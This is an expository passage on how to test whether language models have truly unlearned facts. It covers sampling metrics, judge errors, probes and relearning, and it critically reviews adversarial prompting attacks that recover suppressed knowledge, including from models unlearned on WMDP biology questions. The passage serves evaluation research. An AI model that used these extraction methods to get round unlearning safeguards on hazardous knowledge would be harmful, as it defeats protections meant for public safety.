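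Some unlearning methods deliberately change how varied a model's replies are. One method in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) trains the model to give less varied replies to questions about facts it is meant to forget, so that those facts are less likely to appear in some of the replies. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) does the opposite by spreading probability more evenly over the most likely next tokens. After such training, semantic entropy can still measure how varied the replies are, but it no longer indicates whether the model retains the fact.

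Repeated sampling is more direct when the true answer turns up. In the third row of the table, a tester who took only the most probable reply would see "Turku" and miss the three leaks. *Leak@k* (2025) addresses this problem by checking whether a fact appears in any of k sampled replies. But extra attempts give an ignorant model more chances to guess correctly. If an unlearned model names Visby in 5% of replies, it has a 40% chance of naming it at least once in ten attempts. A reference model that names it in only 2% of replies still has an 18% chance, so the tester has to compare the two rates.

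Rewording the question can find facts that sampling misses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put trivia questions to two ordinary models in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and levels of randomness. They sorted the questions that a model got wrong at first by what happened under the other conditions. About ten wordings were enough to give fairly stable results:

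| Across all the conditions | Without permission to say "I don't know" | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, but sometimes unsure | 2% | 32% |
| Never right and never unsure | 36% | 4% |

On questions in the first row, the right answer typically appeared in only 13% to 17% of the wordings, so asking once would usually miss it. Some of these right answers may be lucky guesses. The other rows show that a model's inventions depend heavily on the prompt. A single instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain turned most of the persistent inventions into admissions of ignorance, without changing what the model had learned.

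The remaining 4% are harder to catch, and detectors based on the model's uncertainty missed half of them. Permission to abstain can also suppress correct answers. Tran found that Qwen2.5-7B used it on 94% of questions it had got wrong twice, but also on 62% of those it had got right twice. A tester who counts admissions should therefore ask each question both with and without permission to abstain.

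### Unlearning or obfuscation

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* that many methods hide a fact among false ones without removing it. They picture a model's knowledge as a network of links, such as the one between the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach and his birthplace, Rantzau. Unlearning removes this link, while obfuscation keeps it and adds false links to Berlin, Geneva or New York, so the model gives a wrong answer but may still recognise the right one.

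Their formal definition uses entropy, here over possible answers rather than groups of sampled replies:

entropy after unlearning ≈ entropy of a model trained without the fact

Obfuscation should fail this test because it moves probability from the true answer to a few false ones, which leaves the model more certain than an ignorant one would be. Sun and colleagues also expect a well-behaved model to say when it doesn't know a fact, and they treat a high refusal rate as a sign that the knowledge was removed.

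DF-MCQ trains a model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. The original model writes 20 passages about each person to be forgotten, and a language model turns these into 300 to 400 questions. The training doesn't need the right answers. It also includes questions about 100 celebrities, on which the model must keep its old predictions. This discourages the model from giving equal probabilities to the options in every question.

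They compared this with WHP+, an improved version of Eldan and Russinovich's substitution method. WHP+ takes passages about unrelated people, puts the forgotten person's name in them, and trains the model on the result. Both methods had to make Llama-3.1-8B forget ten people, two at a time. The tests combined open questions, five-option questions and yes/no questions such as whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau. Some of the false answers in the yes/no questions came from the WHP+ training passages:

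| | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Right on five-option questions | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Entropy over the five options (maximum 1.61) | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| Said yes to the true answer | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Said yes to false answers from WHP+ training | 30% | 100% | 58% |
| Said yes to other false answers | 48% | 100% | 66% |

The five-option questions give reasonable evidence that WHP+ left some knowledge intact, since 37% right corresponds to 21% known after correcting for guessing. But for one pair of people, the WHP+ model got 72% right and the original only 49%, so something besides surviving knowledge must also affect the WHP+ model's score.

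WHP+ also did damage outside the forget set. The model placed Rantzau in the state of New York, although it was supposed to forget only Wattenbach.

The yes/no questions are weaker evidence. A model that answers yes to everything would score 100% on the true answers whether or not it retained the facts, yet Sun and colleagues count WHP+'s unchanged 100% accuracy on them against it. They found that this tendency to answer yes grew stronger as WHP+ hid the facts more effectively. DF-MCQ accepted true answers more often than false ones, which could be a trace of the facts, but only 23 questions had a true answer. When Sun and colleagues used false answers from DF-MCQ's own training questions, it accepted 75% of them, so the difference probably reflects a general tendency to answer yes.

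### Is a flat distribution a sign of removal?

DF-MCQ reached the maximum entropy, to two decimal places, for every pair of people. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge is gone, and *Distinguishable Deletion* similarly checks that the model has no strong preference among outputs. However, DF-MCQ directly trained the model to spread probability evenly across the options. The result shows that the training carried over to new questions about these people, but a model could learn to spread probability evenly whenever Wattenbach's name appears and still store his birthplace. Qian and colleagues' results with a tiny network raised the same doubt.

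Sun and colleagues define the target as the entropy of a model trained without the fact. That isn't necessarily the maximum, so a flat distribution can also miss the target. Such a model might give Visby a probability of 40%, Turku 30% and three other towns 10% each, because of Oskvold's name. Its entropy would then be 1.42, and 1.61 would be too high. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that names can suggest nationalities and that there is no clear boundary between unlearning and obfuscation. But they didn't train a reference model, so they couldn't check whether 1.61 was right.

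The best evidence for their claim is that the model trained with DF-MCQ gave refusals to 93% of open questions, although its training contained none. A trick for choosing letters would be unlikely to have that effect. But the refusals were partly planned, because the team adjusted the learning rate until the model's output stated that it had no information about the person.

Real ignorance also probably doesn't look like refusal. In *FAME* (2025), which tests the unlearning of fictional actors, the reference model gave wrong answers to questions about the actors missing from its training data. The TOFU reference model mostly did the same.

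### Authors who never existed

A simpler check needs no retraining. The tester makes up authors who appear in no training data, gives them names and nationalities like those of the forgotten authors, and asks the same questions about both groups. The forgotten authors in TOFU are also fictitious, but the original model was trained on their profiles. If unlearning has made them unknown to the model, it should answer questions about both groups in the same way.

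*HalluLens* (2025) creates such names by mixing parts of real ones, as in the animal name "Penapis lusitanica", then checks them against a reference list to make sure no real animal has them. Any detail the model gives about such an animal is invented. If the name is for a person, the tester should also search for it, because a plausible name may belong to somebody.

Suppose an unlearned model declines 30 of 40 questions about forgotten authors and 18 of 40 about invented ones. Chance alone would rarely produce this gap of 30 percentage points if the questions were independent. Questions about the same author are less independent, so it is better to use many authors with a few questions each. The tester can also compare how much sampled answers vary and how often the model, when pressed, answers a question it first declined. If it does so just as readily for invented authors, answering under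 pressure can't be a sign of knowledge.

A consistent difference means that the model still carries a trace of the forgotten authors, though that trace may be only a learned reaction to their names. A model trained to decline questions about Oskvold could still react to her name even if it retained no information about her birthplace.

The comparison has to stay within one model, because models differ greatly in how they respond to unfamiliar names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether a range of models recognised people, and found that some often declined to answer while others always produced a confident biography. In a model that never declines, equal abstention rates are uninformative, and only the content of the biographies can show a difference. If a reference model is available, running it on both groups shows whether the names are well matched, because any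 gap in its behaviour must come from the names themselves.

A model probably reacts differently to names it knows. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found some internal features in a small Gemma model that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones, such as the Glibberthorn, an invented plant. An author's name might therefore still register as familiar after unlearning, even if the model gives no correct information about her.

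Equal treatment of the two groups is weaker evidence than a difference between them. A model that declines every question or produces noise for both groups will treat them alike. Training can also aim for equal treatment directly. ReVa moves the activations for forgotten text towards those for unanswerable questions, so a model could treat a forgotten author like an unknown one while retaining some of the facts.

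## Adversarial questioning and its false alarms

A model that declines a question, or answers it wrongly, may answer correctly when the tester asks in another way. Unlearning usually trains the model on a limited set of wordings, and its effect may not extend to others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, give an example from the model that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget Harry Potter. It replied that there was no such character when asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts is, but when asked who Albus Dumbledore is, it replied that he is the headmaster of Hogwarts.

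Testers therefore try to draw out the fact with different prompts. They may reword or translate the question, give the model a role to play, or have it continue a text that breaks off just before the fact. They may also ask many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) argue in *REBEL* that if a model has truly forgotten a fact, no prompt should reliably recover it. But an answer marked correct doesn't always mean that the model kept the fact. The prompt may have contained it, the judge may have accepted a wrong answer, or the model may have guessed.

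### An attack on four methods

Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on all 200 TOFU authors and then made it forget two of them, covering 40 questions. They used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which penalises the true answer and rewards a plausible false one. They had also tried two prompt-based methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, but did not attack those. Neither had a Forget Quality above 0.006 with 20 authors to forget.

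A second language model wrote hostile versions of each question in eight styles and rewrote the ones that failed. A judging model, trained on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. Each method therefore produced 320 replies:

| Model | Forget Quality | Success, direct questions | Success, multiple choice | Average of eight styles |
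|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| Before unlearning | | | | 87.5% |

Three of the four models had a Forget Quality above 0.91. RMU scored lower and leaked the most, but with only 40 questions, a difference of one question moves the score from 0.765 to 0.919, so RMU's lower score means little.

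The adversarial pressure seems to have added little. Direct questions, which had hardly any framing, succeeded more often than the average style against three of the four models. Either these models produced most of the facts when given little more than a plain request, or the judge counted too many replies as leaks.

Plain questions in seven other languages produced far fewer recorded leaks, 33 in 1,116 replies, or 2.95%. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The scoring also changed, with a leak now defined as a word overlap above 0.3, so the lower rate doesn't show that the knowledge was accessible only in English. If the team compared the replies with English reference answers, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would have shared almost no words with them. The German rate was exactly 10%, or four questions in 40, for all four methods, which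 suggests that it depended more on those questions than on how much each model had kept.

### What seven out of ten is worth

The researcher who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's true rate of agreement runs from 35% to 93%. Coin tosses would match the researcher on at least seven of ten decisions about 17% of the time.

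The success rates depend mostly on the replies that the judge flagged. The judge flagged seven of the ten reviewed replies, and the reviewer considered five of those seven to be leaks. Five out of seven is compatible with a true share of 29% to 96%. The judge flagged 233 of the NPO model's 320 replies, so about 68 to 224 of them could be real leaks. This range is only a rough guide, because the team chose the ten replies to cover every method and style.

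Some of the leaks are beyond doubt. The NPO model reproduced a full sentence about how the author Nikolai Abilov's style had been shaped by his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. The AltPO model correctly named the Prix Goncourt as an award won by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model without knowledge of these two writers would be very unlikely to produce either answer.

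Other examples are weaker. The study's main illustration is the SimNPO model's reply that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Another successful attack established that he is male. In a third, the question mentioned Abilov's LGBTQ+ identity and asked how it had influenced his work. The model replied that he explores identity and acceptance. The reviewer counted this as a partial leak, although the question supplied most of the answer.

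The judge's scores could also be badly wrong. The SimNPO model's false reply that scored 0.739 described Al-Kuwaiti's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. A word-for-word correct reply about Abilov's themes scored only 0.412.

Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with word overlap, which Gupta and colleagues take as support for the judge. But ignorant models also score well on word overlap. Yuan and colleagues' reference model, for example, averaged 0.41. The judge would therefore probably find leaks even in a model that had never learned about these authors.

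The low correlations between methods, from −0.02 to 0.29, are some evidence that guessing doesn't explain all the leaks. If the same easy questions had produced most of the leaks, they should have scored high for every method. But errors by the judge would also lower these correlations, so guessing could still be the whole explanation.

### Two audits from 2025

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using a range of rewordings. For each question they recorded the model's written answer and which of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity.

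| Method | Effect of changing the prompt | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, circuit breaking, PB&J | Little | Kept |
| Gradient ascent plus retain training, TAR, RepNoise, RMU with added adversarial training | Little | Reduced |
| ELM | Large for one type of prompt | Kept |

TAR aims to make unlearning hard to undo, RepNoise adds noise to the model's activations on harmful text, and PB&J restricts the directions in which training can change the model's parameters. The methods in the middle row may have resisted partly because their models had become worse at everything.

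Gandikota and colleagues' method, ELM, is the clearest failure. One type of prompt raised its accuracy from around 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. The text this prompt added was unrelated to biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. ELM's 57.3% is also well above the 39.9% that O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model scored on the same questions, though that was a different model.

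The RMU result is harder to interpret. Only 40% of the model's replies were a valid letter, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues scored each invalid reply at 25%, as if the model had guessed, which pulls the total towards chance. Using the letter probabilities instead gave similar results for most methods, so format errors were generally not concealing knowledge of the answers.

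Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried five prompt strategies on six main unlearning algorithms and three benchmarks. The strategies were an obedient role, related examples, hiding the name of the topic, and two kinds of automatically optimised text. Their score is word overlap with a short reference answer:

| Facts and method | Before unlearning | After, plain question | After, most successful strategy |
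|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, refusal training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Famous people, DPO | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| TOFU, refusal training | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| TOFU, NPO | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Harry Potter, substitution | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

DPO, a form of preference training that rewards an invented answer over the true one, held up fairly well, while refusal training on famous people failed completely. NPO had removed nothing about famous people, so it looks as stable as DPO there only because there was nothing to recover. On TOFU, pressure made little difference to either method. The researchers suggest this is because unlearning could train directly on the facts in question, which is seldom possible with knowledge from a model's original training.

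The score on Harry Potter rose partly because of how the team chose the questions. They kept 35 on which the original and unlearned models differed, and the unlearned model had probably just got most of these wrong. Any change of wording was then more likely to raise the score than lower it. The TOFU results are based on as few as 16 questions for the smallest forget set.

### Hints in the prompt

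A prompt can contain the fact it is meant to recover. In the pipeline that Rybak and colleagues built and Gupta and colleagues adapted, one model writes many variants of a question and a judge scores the replies. The best variants then go through another round of rewriting. The model that writes the prompts is given the true answer as a target and instructed not to reveal it.

The rewritten prompts sometimes contain the answer they are meant to elicit. In one published example, the question is where the TOFU author Hina Ameen grew up, and the rewritten prompts state that it was Karachi. The model's reply then mentions Karachi, and the judge scores it 0.95. The model had already named Karachi in answer to the plain question, but the judge scored that reply only 0.20. The earlier reply shows that the fact survived unlearning, whereas the successful attack doesn't, because its prompts supplied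 the answer.

Hints don't have to be readable. Some attacks search for a string of tokens that raises a model's score when placed before every question. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information such a string could hold. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 1,500 bits. Recording the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain every answer that an attack appeared to recover.

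To show that this is a practical problem, they trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP biology questions, then optimised a string on that copy. Placing the string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as information entering through the prompt. The string may also have helped the model use knowledge it already had, since the ordinary model had never been through unlearning. In a separate test on an unlearned model, an optimised string brought accuracy to 53.9% when the model chose a letter but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. A gain that appears in only one format is weak evidence that a fact has survived unlearning.

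Feng and colleagues recommend that testers minimize and report the amount of information an attack could add. By that standard, the prompt that defeated ELM was a good test, but a prompt written by a model that knew the answer is a poor one.

### Strict and lenient judges

Rybak and colleagues used a much stricter judge than Gupta and colleagues did. It accepted only the full name, the exact word or a very close paraphrase, and did not count replies that scored around 0.80. Their models had a billion parameters instead of three billion and had unlearned 20 authors instead of two, so the rates below aren't directly comparable, but the differences are large:

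| Method | Strict judge, plain question | Strict judge, under attack | Lenient judge, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75% | 36.25% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 60.00% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 1.50% | 30.00% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 16.50% | 84.3% |

RMU is the safest of the four in one study and leaks the most in the other. The size of the models may explain some of the difference. RMU also often produces made-up or broken text, which gives a judge with a low threshold many chances to find something that resembles the answer.

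A strict judge makes mistakes too. It missed the plain reply that named Karachi, so the rates in the first column are probably too low, which exaggerates how much the attack added. A strict judge also can't filter out lucky guesses, because a correct guess matches the reference answer.

### Many tries

If a model gives a fact with probability q in each reply, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent replies is

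1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose an unlearned model answers "Visby" in 2% of its replies about Maren Oskvold, and a reference model guesses it in 1%:

| Replies | Unlearned model, q = 2% | Reference model, q = 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 9 points |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A model that never learned the fact has a 63% chance of appearing to leak it, so an 87% chance for the unlearned model does not show that unlearning failed completely. With 1,000 replies, the test can no longer distinguish the two models.

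In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn use repeated sampling to set an upper limit on q. If none of n replies leaks, the limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 replies this is about 3%, so a hundred clean replies don't rule out a leak in the next hundred. They also propose a score for use during development, the average leakage plus twice its standard deviation. The score is 0.2 if every reply reveals a fifth of the answer, but 1.0 if one reply in five reveals all of it and the rest reveal nothing, even though the average leakage is the same. Weighting rare, complete leaks this heavily is appropriate when the information is a password. Neither measure accounts for guessing.

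*Leak@k* estimates the score of the most revealing of k replies. When each reply either leaks or doesn't, this is simply the chance of at least one leak. The tester draws n replies, of which c leak, and calculates

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain no leak. With 4 leaks in 200 replies, leak@10 is 18.7%. Using all 200 replies gives a steadier estimate than drawing ten and checking those.

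The paper applies this to TOFU with a small Llama model, using a separate language model to decide whether each reply implies the true answer. It concludes that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. Its own results include a reference model, which puts the other figures in a different light:

| Model | One reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
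| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Reference model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The reference model "leaked" 62.2% of facts that it had never learned. Without that baseline, BLUR-NPO's 55.2% would look alarming, but it is below the rate that ignorance produces. RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples the model's replies during training and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. Its 4.1% leak rate shows excellent protection against extraction, but it is too far below the reference rate to reflect ignorance. The model may have learned to avoid the right answers.

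The reference model must have guessed some answers often and others hardly ever. If it had a 16.9% chance of guessing correctly on every question, eight replies would have included the answer 77% of the time, not 38%. One example in the paper comes from a news story about a bus to Hel, in Poland, whose route number changed from 666 to 669. A reference model that had never seen the story gave 669 in at least one of 64 replies.

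An attack that searches through thousands of prompts also asks the same question repeatedly. Rybak and colleagues allowed up to 4,220 prompts per question. On a sample of 100 WMDP questions, they stopped each search as soon as the right letter became the most probable of the four, and success rates ranged from 31% to 93%. A model that knew nothing and changed its choice at random with each wording would choose the right letter at least once in ten prompts 94% of the time. Real models change their choices less freely, and the differences between methods may partly reflect how easily a new wording changes each model's choice.

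### Counting only the excess

The remedy is to put a reference model through the same attack and count only what the unlearned model reveals beyond it. The original model shows the most that the attack can recover, so the share of recoverable knowledge that survives is roughly

(unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

For NPO in the table above, this gives 31% with one reply and 47% with 128 replies. NPO left some knowledge behind, though much less than its raw leakage of 74.5% suggests.

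Gupta and colleagues' study doesn't provide enough data for this calculation, because they attacked the original model but no reference model. If a reference model had scored 20% with their judge, the NPO model's 72.8% would mean that 78% of the recoverable knowledge survived. If it had scored 60%, the figure would be 47%, and at 70% it would be 16%. The word-for-word leaks show that some facts survived, but we can't tell how many from the success rates.

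Most of this work has the same gap. Rybak and colleagues compared their attack with plain questions and repeated sampling, but not with an ignorant model. Jang and colleagues used a 25% baseline, which is too low for questions that a model can partly guess from the options. Chen, Zhang and colleagues took the highest word overlap in 50 replies, also without comparing it with an ignorant model's. Only *Leak@k* reports a reference model's results, but it doesn't subtract them.

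Researchers who study metrics already use this kind of control. Dorna and colleagues graded metrics by testing them on models that had learned the facts and models that hadn't. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) did the same for 20 metrics, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the approach to models that handle pictures as well as text. An attack together with its judge is also a metric, and could be checked the same way.

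A fair comparison requires a fresh search on the reference model, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Prompts tuned to the unlearned model would work less well on the reference model, making the excess look larger than it is.

A tester without a reference model can still check for some false alarms by running the attack with a false answer. The prompt writer and the judge would receive "Narvik" as Oskvold's birthplace instead of "Visby", and the search would try to make the model say it. If the attack elicits false birthplaces almost as often as true ones, its successes come mostly from hints, a lenient judge or lucky guesses. The false answers must be as plausible as the true ones and must not be answers that unlearning trained the model to give.

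## Probes and relearning: looking for knowledge the answers do not show

Even adversarial questioning shows only what a model outputs. A tester with a copy of the model can also read its activations while it processes a question, or train it a little further and see which facts reappear in its answers.

### Reading the activations

For each token, every layer of a language model produces several thousand activations. A linear probe is a formula that tries to read one piece of information from them:

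probe score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

The h's are the activations, the w's are weights that the tester fits to examples, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. *LUMOS* (2026) uses such probes to find out whether a model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones:

1. Write out each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.
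2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations at the last token, after every layer.
3. For each layer, fit the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones on some of the questions.
4. Pick the layer whose probe does best on a second group of questions, and report that probe's scores on a third.

If the probe scores "Visby" high and "Turku" low as Maren Oskvold's birthplace, the activations contain information that may not appear in the model's reply.

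The logit lens needs no fitting. After the last layer, a model multiplies its activations by a table of weights to give every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit), then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to the activations from an earlier layer. A tester might find that "Visby" has a probability of 1% after layer 10, 40% after layer 24 and almost zero at the end, which would suggest that the last layers suppress a fact the middle layers still supply. Ling and colleagues used this general kind of readout for their layer-by-layer estimates for "Unknown".

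*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used the lens to explain why unlearning sometimes fails. When the training changed only layer 30, near the end of the model, the average probability of the correct answer inside the model barely changed in English, from 29.39% to 29.42%. Changing layer 2 damaged the model's handling of other languages, and the layers that worked were between these two.

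The lens can miss a fact if earlier layers hold it in a form that the final step can't decode. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) therefore trains a separate copy of the final step for each layer, using part of the forget set, and tests it on the rest. On TOFU, WMDP and a third benchmark, these copies recovered answers from the activations of models that no longer gave them. But the copies are trained on forgotten facts, so the main objection to probes applies to them too.

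### When the probe learns the fact

A probe with several thousand weights can fit almost any set of labels for a few hundred questions. If the tester trains the probe on the fact that Oskvold comes from Visby, it can learn to connect the activations for her name with that town. This only requires activations that distinguish her name from other names, which any model that can process text will have.

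Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained a second probe on random labels, which it could only memorise. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 85% on true birthplaces and 80% on shuffled ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so it could be memorising most of the answers it gets right. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes had higher selectivity than more complex probes of similar accuracy.

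The shuffling has to preserve any shortcut the tester wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes to predict success on a task from a model's internal states. Success was more common at some positions in the reasoning than at others, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes still outperformed this control. For birthplaces, the tester should shuffle towns among authors with similar names. Otherwise the real probe could outperform the control just by linking Scandinavian surnames to Scandinavian towns.

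*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises shuffled-label controls because the best solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the model as well as the probe. This is a problem for unlearning tests because a method that scrambles activations could lower scores on both the real task and the control.

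Testing the probe on facts left out of its training is a stronger control. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained its probes only on artificial-language text that followed the rules a model was supposed to keep, then tested them on text that used deleted rules. With real facts, a tester could train a probe to read the birthplaces of authors in the retain set and then apply it to Oskvold. The probe could not have learned her birthplace in training, though it could still predict it from her name.

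However, this makes failure harder to interpret, since unlearning may have moved the fact to a place this probe doesn't cover. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found something similar in image classifiers that learned one task after another. Probes for the old task got much worse after the new training, but a simple linear realignment of the activations restored most of their accuracy.

The remaining control is to train the same probe on a reference model. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), probes for the forgotten class did better on models from two unlearning methods than on a retrained model. The gaps were about 5 and 7 points on a common set of small photographs, and 16 and 17 points on a COVID-19 image set. These gaps, rather than the probes' raw accuracy, are the evidence of surviving knowledge.

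### Distance from a retrained model

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) report probe results whose interpretation depends heavily on the reference. They trained image classifiers on ten classes of small photographs, made them forget one class, and then trained a linear probe on all ten, including the forgotten one. On a model retrained without that class, the probe recognised 45.1% of the forgotten images, compared with 10% for blind guessing. The retrained model had learned nothing about the class from this dataset, so the probe must have learned to recognise it from features the model had developed for other pictures.

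The team also measured how similarly two models represent the same images. Within each model, they compared the activations for every pair of images, after subtracting the averages. If aᵢⱼ is the similarity between images i and j in one model and bᵢⱼ is the same in the other, the score is

CKA = Σ aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ / √(Σ aᵢⱼ² × Σ bᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 if the two models' similarities are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Ten retrained models that differed only in their random seeds gave a normal range of 0.78 to 0.84 for the forgotten class. All seven unlearning methods scored below that range, including several that never labelled an image with the forgotten class.

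Finally, the team trained the models on five forgotten images and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) before they recognised 90% of new images from that class:

| Model | Similarity to retrained models | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Epochs to relearn | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) | 36–58% |
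| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% | | |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) | 77–78% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% | Not reached (0 of 3 runs) | |

Distance from the retrained models doesn't measure surviving knowledge. The original model, which has unlearned nothing, was closer to them than SCRUB or Amnesiac. POUR-D ended up closer than SSD but relearned faster, while Amnesiac was by far the most distant and didn't relearn at all.

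SCRUB's quick recovery is also weak evidence of retained knowledge. A model that scores at least 90% on one class and 0% on all the others is probably giving every picture the same label, which requires no knowledge of the class. The evidence is convincing for POUR-D and SSD, which relearned the class sooner than any retrained model and kept most of their accuracy on the other classes. The probe had also found more information about the class in these two models before relearning began.

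An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one because of its training history, even if no knowledge survives. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then had each copy unlearn the same dataset. With gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the log-probability of the unwanted replies fell by 5.3 to 7.9 when their dataset had come earlier in training, but by only 0.2 when it had come last. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the predictions of two such copies diverge exponentially as gradient ascent continues. Every unlearned model has a different training history from a retrained one, and Yong and colleagues' normal range allows for different random seeds but not for different histories.

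The distance between two models' activations can even be independent of their answers. Yong and colleagues prove that a model can give exactly the same outputs as a retrained one and still have different activations, because the final step ignores some directions in them. Suppose unlearning adds the same vector in one of these directions whenever a question concerns a forgotten author. Someone examining the activations could then tell that Oskvold is on the list of forgotten authors, but not where she was born.

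The direction of the difference is somewhat more informative than its size. For POUR-D and a related method, the mismatch was concentrated along the direction in which retraining had moved the activations, more than for random directions or for differences between retrained models. The original model showed the same pattern, which is consistent with part of the class remaining. A useful further control would apply each unlearning method to a retrained model, which has nothing to forget, and measure how far the method moves it. Without such a control, distance from a reference shows only that unlearning has failed to reproduce retraining. The same limit applies to the activation distances that Khan and colleagues reported.

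### Relearning tests

Relearning tests, like the retraining check that Dorna and colleagues applied to metrics, compare how fast an unlearned model and a reference model learn the forgotten facts. If the unlearned model needs 20 training steps to recover them and the reference model needs 200 to learn them, the unlearned model probably retained something useful. Researchers had timed relearning for several years, usually by training on the forgotten facts themselves. Without a reference model, researchers using that design can't tell whether a model is recovering knowledge it retained or learning the facts again.

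Two papers first posted in 2024 introduced designs that avoid the problem. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) retrained unlearned models on material related to a forgotten fact but not containing it. They made a small model forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on questions about those authors, leaving out every question that mentioned one chosen book by each. Before unlearning, the model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning, it named "Tensor Law" instead. After retraining, it named *Le Petit Sultan* again, although the retraining questions never mentioned that title. The method recovered more than 70% of the missing titles when the unlearning had been light, and fewer when it had gone on for longer.

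A simpler experiment suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists contained seven repetitions of the pair, the model put "Mark" after "Anthony" in all 100 tests, and with only one repetition it never did. Unlearning had made each name less likely but left the link between them, so relearning "Anthony" brought back "Mark". Training on gibberish instead produced "Mark" in 9% of tests, so a little of the effect does not depend on related material.

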